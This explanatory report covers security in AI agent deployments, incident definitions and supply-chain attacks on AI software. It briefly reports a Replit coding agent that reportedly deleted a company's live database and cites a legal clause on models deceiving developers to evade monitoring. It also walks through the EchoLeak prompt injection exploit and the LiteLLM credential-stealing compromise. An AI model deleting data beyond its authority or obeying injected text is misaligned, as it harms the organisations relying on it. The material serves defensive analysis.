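# Security incidents in AI agent deployments: compromised components, protocol weaknesses and how often they cause harm

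## How an agent deployment is put together, and who controls each part

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to use and acts on the results. Organisations use agents to answer customers, write and test software, and move records between business systems. An agent usually holds access keys, runs software written by outsiders and calls services operated by other companies, and an attacker may exploit any of these. An agent can also do damage with its access when nobody has attacked it. Researchers have found many flaws in agent software and demonstrated many attacks, but these findings do not establish how often real organisations are harmed. They also do not establish who could have prevented the harm, because several parties supply the parts of a single deployment.

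The developer is the company that makes the model or the agent product, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The deploying organisation runs the agent for its own work and connects it to its own systems. Other people write the add-ons and software packages the agent uses, and others run the catalogues the agent downloads them from.

A firm that sells invoicing software might use an agent to work through its bug reports. A customer files a ticket saying that exported invoices carry the wrong date. The agent reads the ticket, calls a tool that looks up the customer's account, installs a date-handling package to reproduce the fault, and writes a corrected record to the firm's database.

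### The model and the program around it

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it needs an agent program around it to open a ticket or access a database. Engineers often call this program the harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses the term for the software and settings through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools and affects things outside itself.

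At the invoicing firm, the agent program fetches the ticket and gives it to the model with the firm's standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model responds with text that names a tool and the values to pass to it. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far, and sends it all back to the model to continue. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes this as a loop of planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting, which runs until the agent completes the task or needs a person's input.

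*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) points out that input and output filters cover a plain model, which takes one input and gives one output. An agent runs in a loop, keeping information from one step to the next and calling privileged tools, and harm can come from a series of actions even if the firm authorised each one.

Permissions are also part of the agent program. In Anthropic's own products, a user can set each action to run freely, wait for approval or stay blocked. The firm might let its agent read accounts without asking but require a person's approval before it writes to the database. Approvals work less well on long tasks. Anthropic reports that when a job needs dozens of them, users sometimes stop paying attention to the requests.

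### How the agent reaches outside tools

The account lookup runs over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that agents use to find and call outside tools. Anthropic published it in November 2024 and has since donated it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares MCP with three other protocols, including Google's Agent2Agent, which agents use to hand tasks to one another. In July 2026, MCP's maintainers reported on their blog that the main software kits for building MCP programs were getting close to half a billion downloads a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated build systems download the same kit repeatedly, so the figure indicates heavy use but not how many organisations use the kits.

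The agent program acts as the host and runs one or more clients inside it. Each client connects to exactly one MCP server, a program that offers tools or data. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host decides which connections to permit and enforces the user's consent, and a server should receive only the information it needs, never the whole conversation.

Before calling any tool, the client requests the server's list of tools. Each entry gives a tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts. One entry at the invoicing firm might have the name "look_up_account", the description "Returns the contact address and recent invoices for a customer", and a customer number as its input. The agent program adds these entries to the model's prompt. When the ticket requires account details, the model picks the tool by its description and fills in the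 customer number. The client sends the call, the server looks up the account, and the client passes the result to the model.

The server's developer writes that description, and the model has little other information when it chooses a tool. The list of tools may also change after the firm reviews it, so the agent may see tools the firm has not reviewed. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, contains two safeguards. Clients must distrust a server's annotations, which are optional statements about how a tool behaves, unless they come from a trusted server. A person should always be able to refuse a call. In technical standards, "must" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so an agent product that never asks anyone to approve a call can still conform.

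A server may run locally or remotely. A local server is a process on the same machine as the agent program and exchanges messages with it directly. A remote server runs on its operator's machines, and the client reaches it over the network. The Model Context Protocol documentation gives the examples of a file-system server that Claude Desktop, an Anthropic application, launches on the user's computer, and a server that the error-monitoring company Sentry runs on its own platform. With a local server, the firm can choose a version and keep it, but it runs somebody else's code on its own machines with whatever access they allow. A remote server puts no new code on the firm's machines, but its operator sees every request the agent sends and can change the server's behaviour at any time without the firm installing anything.

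Users routinely connect several servers at once. MCP keeps the servers separate, but their descriptions and results all enter the same model's context. The maintainers concluded in a March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that risk depends on the whole session and cannot be judged from any single server. A tool that reads accounts and a tool that sends email may each be harmless, but an agent with both can email out customer data.

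### Skills, plugins and packages

Tools let an agent act, and a skill describes a procedure for it to follow. The firm might keep a skill that explains how its engineers reproduce export faults. In the Agent Skills format, a skill is a folder that holds a file of instructions and, optionally, scripts and reference material. When the agent starts, it loads only the name and description of each skill. If a task matches a description, the agent reads the full instructions, follows them, and may run the scripts. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and, according to its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), released it as an open standard that December. Some agent products also accept plugins, bundles that can install skills, MCP servers and settings in one step. The firm wants its agent to obey a skill, unlike a customer's ticket, which is material to work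 on, so whoever writes a skill directly influences what the agent does.

The date-handling package is ready-made code that programmers download from a public catalogue called a registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. One package usually depends on others, which depend on others in turn, so a single install command can bring in code from many strangers. For years npm also allowed every one of those packages to run scripts on the machine during installation. *npm's defaults are bad* (2026) objects that very few packages need this privilege. As of npm version 12, released in July 2026, install scripts run only where a project explicitly allows them, according to *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) from GitHub, which operates npm. The new default stops code that would run during installation, but not code that runs later, when the agent starts a program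 that uses the package.

An agent can choose and install a package in the middle of a task without a programmer reviewing it first. This exposes the organisation to more untrusted code, a risk that six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom list in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026).

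### Stored tokens and the firm's own systems

To use the account service, the agent must send a token, a string of characters that the service accepts in place of a password. Stored tokens give the agent delegated access, meaning permission to act on someone's behalf. Anyone who copies a token typically gets the same permission until it expires or somebody cancels it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that tokens are easier to steal when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. A thief who acts under the agent's identity also leaves log entries that look legitimate, which delays discovery.

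The tokens give access to the firm's own ticket queue, customer database, code and billing records. The agencies describe a hypothetical case similar to the invoicing firm's. An organisation has an agent sort support tickets and retrieve account information. It adds a scheduling component from another supplier without a thorough review and grants broad access when the system starts. An attacker takes over the component. The agent still relies on permissions it checked only at the start, so the attacker can use account-management functions that should need fresh approval each time. The agent is poorly separated from other agents, so the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

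In that scenario, the attacker entered through the scheduling component, and the organisation's own settings determined how far the attack went. The agencies advise organisations to give agents only the access a task requires, to isolate them from one another, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive work. Letting an agent write to a live customer database goes against the last recommendation.

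### Prompt injection

Suppose the customer is dishonest and adds a line to the ticket telling the agent to look up the last fifty customers and paste their addresses into its reply. The agent may comply. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a model will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. The attacker doesn't need a password or access to the agent program. The text can be in a ticket, a web page, a tool's description, the result of a tool call or a file inside a package.

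The weakness comes from the way a model processes text. The agent program joins the firm's instructions, the tool descriptions, the ticket and the tool results into one sequence of words and fragments of words, and the model predicts what comes next. Nothing in this process distinguishes data from instructions, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Agent programs can label the sections, and developers train models to give the firm's instructions more weight than anything in a ticket. This training makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the ticket but cannot rule it out, because the preference is itself a learned tendency in predicting text, and an attacker can keep rewording the request until one version works.

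The article's title compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. Poorly written websites used to paste a visitor's text straight into a database command, so a visitor who typed a fragment of a command could get the database to run it. Programmers fixed this properly with the parameterised query, which keeps the command and the visitor's text separate so that the database can never interpret the text as a command. Language models have no such separation, and David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a fix of that kind. Anthropic, which sells agents, trains its models to recognise injected instructions, monitors traffic for attacks and hires outside testers, but it tells customers that even together these measures don't guarantee protection.

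David C therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker can mislead the model, and to limit what a misled model can do. The worst case is whatever the attacker could do with direct use of the agent's tools. One of his rules is that a model handling text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. At the invoicing firm, an agent reading a customer's ticket could then look up only that customer's account. But the same agent could no longer correct records in the shared database, so the firm would need a separate step for that.

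### Who can fix what

A defence in one part of a deployment often cannot detect an attack on another. Chu states this as a general principle, and the example of the invoicing firm shows why it is plausible. Even a model that resists injected text very well cannot stop a package that steals tokens as soon as it runs, and removing that package from the registry does not cancel the tokens it has already stolen.

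Registry operators can restrict suspect packages themselves, but some of their other protections depend on maintainers adopting them. PyPI's administrators can quarantine a suspect project so that users cannot easily install it (PyPI, 2024). PyPI also offers trusted publishing, in which a project's build service proves its identity at each upload, so maintainers no longer have to store a long-lived upload token that a thief could copy. More than 50,000 projects had adopted trusted publishing by the end of 2025, and PyPI (2025) reports that it accounted for just over 20% of that year's uploads.

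One organisation can have more than one role. Anthropic makes models, agent products and skills, and a deploying organisation that writes its own agent program takes on part of the developer's work. The maintainers of the MCP standard control its rules, but a fix to those rules protects a deployment only after the makers of its clients and servers adopt it.

| Party | What it controls | What it can fix |
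|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training; in its own agent products, the MCP client, the approval prompts and the default permissions | Make the model harder to mislead; correct flaws in the agent program; ship safer defaults |
| Maker of an add-on or package | The code, tool descriptions and instructions inside it; the account that publishes it; the machines behind a remote server | Release a corrected version; secure the publishing account; repair a remote server directly |
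| Registry operator | The rules for publishing; which packages stay available; for npm, the defaults of the install command | Quarantine or remove a package; demand stronger proof of identity from publishers; switch off risky defaults |
| Deploying organisation | The add-ons, packages and versions that the agent may use; its tokens and permissions; the systems within its reach | Narrow the agent's access; replace stolen tokens; separate the agent from sensitive systems; install other parties' corrections |

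## What counts as a security incident

A security team could encounter the dishonest ticket at the invoicing firm in several forms. If the firm's agent follows instructions hidden in tickets, that flaw is a vulnerability, whether or not anyone exploits it. If a researcher builds a copy of the agent, sends it a poisoned ticket and gets back fifty invented addresses, that is a demonstrated attack, which works but has no victim. If a criminal sends the same ticket to the real agent and gets nothing, that is an attempted attack. Realised harm requires a consequence for a real person or organisation, such as the criminal obtaining a customer's address.

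People use "incident" for all of these, and related terms are just as loose. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition of an attack from the international standard ISO/IEC 27000. That definition covers any attempt to damage, steal or gain unauthorised access to an asset, so a failed attempt still counts as an attack. A CVE entry records a flaw but does not show that anyone has exploited it.

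*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. It counts near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, as incidents. Legislators have mostly defined narrower terms, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares. A "serious incident" under the EU AI Act requires actual harm, such as a death or serious damage to property. Under California's SB 53, a law for developers of the most advanced models, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. But a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can qualify before anyone is hurt, if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

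A broad definition is useful to engineers who want to fix flaws before they do damage. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries routinely collect near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. But a broad definition gives a misleading measure of how often organisations suffer harm, because ten flaws that one researcher finds in a product would count as much as ten thefts from firms.

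### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, a company that sells security tools for AI products, built an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's work email and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack step by step. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. The instructions are worded as if they were meant for the employee, which got them past the filter Microsoft used to detect injected prompts. Nothing happens until the employee asks Copilot a question and Copilot retrieves the email while looking for the answer. Copilot then follows the instructions and puts sensitive material from the employee's files into a web address in its reply.

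Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The link was the address of an image, so the employee's browser tried to load it without a click. Microsoft also allowed images to load only from approved sites. The researchers got around this with an approved Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request. The attacker's server then received a request containing the stolen text.

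Aim reported the flaw privately, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June. EchoLeak was a vulnerability and a demonstrated attack, but nobody has documented a victim. Dark Reading's *Researchers Detail Zero-Click Copilot Exploit 'EchoLeak'* (2025) reported no known case of a compromised customer and quoted Microsoft thanking Aim for a report that let it act "before our customers were impacted". The malicious email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so a victim would have seen little sign of the attack. Outsiders therefore depend largely on what Microsoft could see in its own records to know whether anyone was harmed.

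Reddy and Gujral nevertheless call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit in their subtitle. The term is accurate in that Microsoft's customers were using the product, and they write in the paper that the private report prevented harm. But someone compiling a list of breaches from titles would probably include EchoLeak.

Severity scores can lead to the same mistake. In GCVE's public record, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or critical. The US National Vulnerability Database gives it 7.5 because its analysts did not count the damage as spreading beyond the flawed component or including tampering with data. Both scores describe how bad exploitation could be. In a separate field for whether exploitation has occurred, the US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none".

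### The OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database

Two public collections supply many of the incident counts that people cite. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs one of them. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard, and EchoLeak fits this definition.

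The monitor finds events through a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. One language model discards groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the group gets the majority label. The methodology gives two different figures for the number of incidents and hazards found each day, about ten and thirty. Coverage that appears more than four days after an event is likely to be recorded as a separate event, so the same event can be counted twice.

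In late November 2026 the OECD listing held about 19,438 incidents and hazards. Some of its labels contradict the OECD's own definition. SearchLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker take emails and files after a single click on a Microsoft link. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) classifies it as an incident on the grounds that someone had exploited the flaw before Microsoft patched it. But according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, the security firm Varonis had demonstrated the attack as a proof of concept, and Microsoft had no evidence of malicious use. OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025) also applies the incident label, even though it states that no exploitation was confirmed.

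The opposite error also occurs. OECD's *Malicious AI Agent Supply Chain Attack Exploits MCP Server Lookalikes* describes an attack, observed over four months, in which criminals imitated MCP servers to steal credentials. The entry is labelled a "hazard", with the explanation that no incident had yet occurred. These entries are too few to estimate an error rate for a list of 19,000, but they show that an "incident" label in the monitor is not enough evidence that there was a victim.

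Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide whether it describes an incident, defined as an alleged harm or near-harm event implicating an AI system. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five things for editors to check: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. To assess the causal role, editors consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The database records allegations without determining whether they are true.

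The guide counts an event as near harm only if it was heading towards harm until something outside the system stopped it. That includes a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts its power, but usually not one that detects the fault and shuts itself down. Editors normally exclude security demonstrations that caused no harm, though they can file a vulnerability as an "issue", a category for harm that has yet to occur or be detected. In the AI Incident Database's example, altered street signs that fool image-recognition software are not an incident because nobody has exploited the weakness, but a near miss on a real street would be. EchoLeak would be an issue under the same rule.

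The collections also differ in what one entry represents. In March 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,366 incidents drawn from 5,499 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The database's editors attach later articles, lawsuits and official findings to the original incident, and may record a coordinated campaign as a single incident. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025 and estimated that these covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. The estimate is much larger than the number of entries because some entries described statements about whole groups of users.

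The OECD monitor has the same problem. One entry from 27 November 2026 covers more than 1,000 data breaches in South Korea, which its summary attributes to hackers using AI. Those breaches may not have involved any agent that the victims were running.

### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) tried to maintain these distinctions for agents in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, academic papers and court records, and collected 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. They required each record to have a working link and a word-for-word quotation that supported it, and set aside another 52 leads for which they could not retrieve this support.

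Each record has separate labels for how the event became public, what part the AI played, and whether it had consequences for a real party. A proof of concept against a live product is labeled "demonstrated" unless it affected somebody. Kumar and colleagues give EchoLeak this label, noting that Reddy and Gujral call it "real-world" in their title but that no harm to customers has been documented.

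Each event has one of four labels for how it became public. "In the wild" covers attacks and attempts observed outside research. A "safety failure" has no attacker, as when a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database. "Responsible disclosure" covers flaws that people found in released products and reported to the maker, and "research demonstration" covers attacks that researchers staged. The table gives the number of records with realised harm in each class. The last column covers only records in which a generative system, such as a language model, itself took the action.

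| Disclosure class | Realised harm, full catalogue | Realised harm, generative agent acted |
|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 92 of 110 | 44 of 56 |
| Safety failure | 87 of 92 | 34 of 38 |
| Responsible disclosure | 2 of 199 | 2 of 164 |
| Research demonstration | 3 of 86 | 1 of 78 |
| Total | 184 of 487 (38%) | 81 of 336 (24%) |

The AI's causal role, as labelled in each record, determines which records belong in the last column. An agent acted in 380 of the 487 records, and 124 of those involved realised harm. The AI system was the target in 69 records, 29 of them with harm. In another 36, a person acted on what the AI had produced, and 31 of those ended in harm. In the remaining two, a model only gave a response, and nobody was harmed. Of the 380 records in which an agent acted, 44 involve non-generative systems, such as driverless vehicles, and removing them leaves the 336.

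Kumar and colleagues' main result is that 81 of those 336 records, or 24%, involved realised harm. The table shows that 242 of the records are researchers' disclosures and demonstrations, of which three involved harm. The other 94 records include 78 cases of harm. If researchers had published twice as many findings, with harm equally rare among them, the overall share would have fallen to about 15% even though no organisation would have been safer.

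A few prolific publishers have a large effect on the share of records with realised harm, which is 24% across all 336 records. The website Embrace the Red supplied 75 records, none with realised harm, and excluding it raises the share to 31%. Excluding the ten largest sources, which account for 170 records but only 14 cases of harm, raises it to 40%. Kumar and colleagues ran these tests to find out how much the result depends on individual sources, and they warn that no count in the catalogue estimates how often agents fail. The 40% is no closer to a true rate than the 24%, because the catalogue doesn't record how many agents ran without trouble and successful defences are seldom reported.

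The same mixture makes it impossible to separate the effect of autonomy on harm from the effect of who reported the event. Realised harm appears in 8% of the catalogue's records about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. But attacks in the wild and safety failures make up 33 of the 59 records on fully autonomous agents, and only 7 of the 83 on assistants. The other 76 records on assistants come from researchers' disclosures and demonstrations, and only one of those involved realised harm.

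Even the 81 harmful records are too broad a count of security incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish security, which protects an AI system from malicious outsiders, from safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system. Of the 81, 34 are safety failures with no attacker, 44 are attacks in the wild, and three are cases that researchers brought to light. One record can cover a campaign with many victims, so 44 is not the number of organisations harmed.

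Kumar and colleagues all work for Anaconda, a software company that sells agent-security products, and they declare this as a conflict of interest. Such a company has a reason to make harm look common, but their treatment of EchoLeak and their warning about rates both go against that interest. The labels are less certain than the exact percentages suggest. One curator assigned or settled them, and a second person could see those labels while checking every record, so the check does not show whether two people working separately would have agreed.

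The catalogue is more useful for finding gaps in tests than for measuring risk. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, each of which places an attacker's instruction in a tool's response. An agent could pass all of them and still delete a database with no attacker involved, as the agent on Replit reportedly did.

### Unused packages and break-ins at AI companies

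Suppose someone publishes a malicious package, and it is downloaded 5,000 times before the registry removes it. Publishing it was an attempted attack. The download count does not show that the code ran or stole anything, since automated systems also download packages and a downloaded package may never be used. Under the OECD's definition, the event would be a hazard if an AI system was involved.

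Whether the event would qualify for the AI Incident Database depends on why the code never ran. If an engineer happened to spot the package just before an agent started it, the event could qualify as near harm. If npm's new default blocked the install script, the event probably would not qualify, because a safeguard worked as designed. A package that a person chose and installed without an agent would fail the causal test.

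Kumar and colleagues counted one research demonstration as realised harm because it had more than 30,000 genuine downloads and companies had used it in their code repositories. In another, attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 users who had not consented. The second demonstration affected real people's computers, but the first is harder to reconcile with the rule that a real party must suffer a consequence, because downloading and using a component is not itself a loss.

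A firm that finds the package may replace all its tokens as a precaution, which takes staff time even if nobody stole one. Kumar and colleagues class a case involving 11,908 working credentials as realised harm partly because keys were replaced or cancelled. That is defensible if harm includes the work of responding, but the resulting count will include firms that lost no data.

A break-in at an AI company raises the opposite problem, because it can cause real harm without involving an agent. Suppose a thief guesses a password and copies a model developer's staff records. The theft violates the staff's privacy, but no agent was attacked or took part. Atherton and McGregor exclude such events, since an AI company's involvement does not make AI a cause of the harm. Kumar and colleagues also require a mechanism specific to agents, such as tool use or delegated access. The OECD monitor's definition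 would exclude the theft too, but its search starts from news tagged with AI topics, so the story could be collected and a language model would then classify it.

The classification changes if the thief also takes tokens that customers' agents use. Those customers would then be exposed through a supplier they trusted, and any theft from their systems would count as realised harm in an agent deployment, even if the thief never sent any input to a model.

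## Compromised software packages beneath the agent

An attacker can also steal an organisation's tokens through the software packages its agent uses. Suppose the date-handling package at the invoicing firm is genuine and well maintained. An attacker steals the credential its maintainer uses to publish new versions and uploads a version containing malicious code. The firm's agent then installs the latest version from the registry. Depending on how the attacker wrote it, the malicious code runs during installation, when a program loads the package, or every time the programming language starts. It searches the machine for passwords, keys and tokens and sends them to the attacker. If one of those tokens can be used to publish another package, the attacker can repeat the process with that package.

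According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), most malware on the registry arrives as a new package, often with a name close to that of a popular one. Users can avoid these lookalikes by checking the name, but that doesn't protect them from a compromised version of the right package, which also reaches everyone who already uses it.

### The March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets an application call models from many companies through a single interface. Teams can also run it as a shared proxy server that stores their API keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI.

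The attack began five days earlier with Trivy, an open-source scanner that checks software for known flaws. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) reports that attackers used stolen credentials to release a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March. They also pointed 76 of the 77 version labels on the component that runs Trivy in GitHub's build service to malicious code, so projects that used an older version's label received it too. Over the next four days the campaign spread through npm packages and reached tools made by Checkmarx, another security company. Investigators link the campaign to a group called TeamPCP, and Australian police have since charged two alleged members, according to Martin's *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026).

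LiteLLM ran the Trivy scanner every time its build system tested new code. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes what LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer believe went wrong. The build system downloaded Trivy without specifying a version, so it picked up the malicious one. Every step of the build shared one environment, which also held the long-lived credentials for publishing releases, so the scanner could read them even though it didn't need them. The attackers then uploaded their own versions of LiteLLM straight to PyPI, bypassing the company's release process.

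Both versions gathered cloud credentials, database passwords, keys for logging in to servers, and secrets stored in build systems. The malware encrypted all this and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. It also installed a program that kept checking for further instructions. The malware in version 1.82.7 ran only when an application loaded LiteLLM's proxy. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, even for a program that never uses LiteLLM.

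A mistake in that startup file exposed the attack. The file launched a new Python process, which read the same file and launched another, until the machine ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that this happened to an engineer named McMahon, who traced the crash to LiteLLM and published the finding through the company FutureSearch. An MCP plugin for the code editor Cursor had installed LiteLLM as a dependency, without McMahon asking for it.

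Accounts differ on how long the bad versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes. PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with 1 hour 19 minutes before the first report and about as long again before the quarantine. PyPI's figure deserves the most weight, because PyPI received the reports and imposed the quarantine. An organisation checking old build logs would wrongly rule out exposure from an installation at noon UTC if it relied on the 40-minute figure. LiteLLM's advice to check any installation up to 16:00 UTC is safer.

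### How many organisations the March attack harmed

FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads of the two versions in PyPI's public logs over 46 minutes, or about 1,000 a minute. PyPI counted more than 119,000 over two and a half hours, or about 780 a minute. The counts differ mostly because they cover different lengths of time.

Neither figure is a count of victims. LiteLLM gets 15 to 20 million installs a week, which makes sense only if automated build systems download it again for each job, so one company's build system could account for hundreds of the 119,000 downloads. Of the downloads FutureSearch counted, 14,532 were of version 1.82.7, whose malicious code ran only on machines that loaded the proxy.

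FutureSearch counts each of the 23,142 downloads of version 1.82.8 made with Python's standard installer as one environment where the malware ran. This is closer to a count of infections, but an environment may be a temporary machine that exists for two minutes and holds no secrets. The logs also don't record whether a firewall stopped the stolen data from leaving.

The clearest public confirmation of harm came from Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts to produce training data for companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it had suffered a breach, which may have exposed company and user data. Reports that the thieves also took its customers' datasets were unconfirmed at the time. SecurityWeek's *Mercor Hit by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* adds that the extortion group Lapsus$, which has a reason to exaggerate, claimed to have taken 4 terabytes of data.

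Mercor also said it was one of thousands of affected firms, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. Mercor could investigate its own systems but had no obvious way to count other victims. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an AI-generated summary, nevertheless states the number as fact. It also reports that Meta halted its work with Mercor.

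Better evidence emerged in August from the security company Hudson Rock, which found an archive of 433,909 files, including 118,829 copies of data from build machines, which it tied to 2,488 business domains. Another company, CloudSEK, estimated that the attack may have exposed more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* gives both sets of numbers. CloudSEK's pipeline figure probably counts files, because it nearly matches the number of files in Hudson Rock's archive, most of which did not come from build machines.

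These figures also cover more than LiteLLM. A third analysis, by StepSecurity, found 78,330 secrets from 2,186 organisations across the whole campaign, from 19 to 24 March. Some of those organisations may have lost their secrets through Trivy without ever installing LiteLLM, and Corgea (2026) warns against attributing all the losses to LiteLLM. Gridinsoft's *LiteLLM Breach May Have Exposed 2,500+ Organizations* (2026) advises an organisation that finds its name in the data to confirm the compromise in its own logs. Even if all 2,488 domains belonged to LiteLLM's users, there would have been about 48 downloads per domain.

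An organisation whose working keys have been stolen has been harmed, even if it only has to replace them. The August data therefore suggests that the campaign harmed up to roughly two thousand organisations. It doesn't show how many of them the attackers went on to break into, or how many were running agents.

### Worms and the Shai-Hulud campaigns

In the LiteLLM case, the attackers chose their next target after each theft, a step that a worm automates. During the March campaign, the same attackers released a worm on npm that stole publishing tokens and looked up which packages each token could publish. It then raised each package's version number, copied the original description page so that nothing looked different, and republished the package with the malware inside. Datadog lists 47 packages in the worm's first wave.

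The best-known worms of this kind share the name Shai-Hulud. The first struck npm in September 2025, shortly after a separate attack had poisoned 18 widely used packages to steal cryptocurrency. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* reports that the official JavaScript kit for building MCP programs depends on the compromised packages. Many MCP servers were therefore at risk even though the attackers had not targeted them. A server was harmed only if somebody installed or rebuilt it while the bad versions were available. Stacklok's scan measured exposure rather than harm.

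Later campaigns affected AI software more directly. On 11 May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages in an attack that researchers called "Mini Shai-Hulud". One of the PyPI packages was the official Python library of Mistral AI, a French model developer. LiteLLM can call Mistral's models but was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly rather than through that library, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). In June, a variant on PyPI infected packages that had MCP-related names and searched for the keys of AI coding assistants, according to *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026).

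A thief who steals the key to an AI assistant can use the victim's account. An agent's configuration file often lists the services the agent can reach and the tokens for them, so a thief who steals the file can use those services without having to trick the agent.

### Pinning versions and waiting before updates

The usual advice is to pin packages, which means naming an exact version so that new releases are not installed automatically. In March, this protected people who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the proxy. The image pinned its dependencies and never included the malware. PyPI compared normal traffic with the malicious downloads and estimated that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned and took the newest release.

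Pinning one package often leaves the packages beneath it free to change. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM, and 2,054 of them (88%) would have accepted the malicious versions. A firm could have pinned one of those 2,054 to an exact version and still received a malicious LiteLLM. A project can prevent this with a lock file, which records the exact version of every package underneath and a hash, or fingerprint, of its contents. But a lock file normally protects only the project's own builds, and someone who installs the finished package usually gets whatever versions are newest that day.

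The security company Corelight measured this effect on MCP servers. One of its administrators had a server pinned to a single release, but over five weeks it ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, although nobody changed its configuration. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the MCP kit and the package that handles encryption. The cause was the launcher, a program that downloads and starts the server when a coding assistant needs it. The launcher ignored the project's lock file and fetched the newest acceptable dependencies each time it rebuilt the environment. Zorz reports that the assistant started one server 162 times in a week. Most starts reused an earlier copy, but a new build appeared about every two days.

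Corelight then examined 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetched dependencies from a public registry at every launch, or at every installation or rebuild. The 35 are not a random sample, so the proportion may differ elsewhere. Corelight found no malware in any of the changed packages, but it showed that a malicious release could have reached these servers without anyone approving an update. The servers on the administrator's workstation made more than 1,600 connections a week to 11 management systems, including the firewall.

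Stricter pinning solved the problem. Corelight installed five servers once from lock files with hashes, started them directly and switched off update checks. None of their packages changed over two weeks and 457 starts. But frozen software also misses security fixes. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched, including some that affected security. Someone has to keep checking frozen packages for newly discovered flaws. James Lagermann, who ran the tests, has the servers he maintains checked every night.

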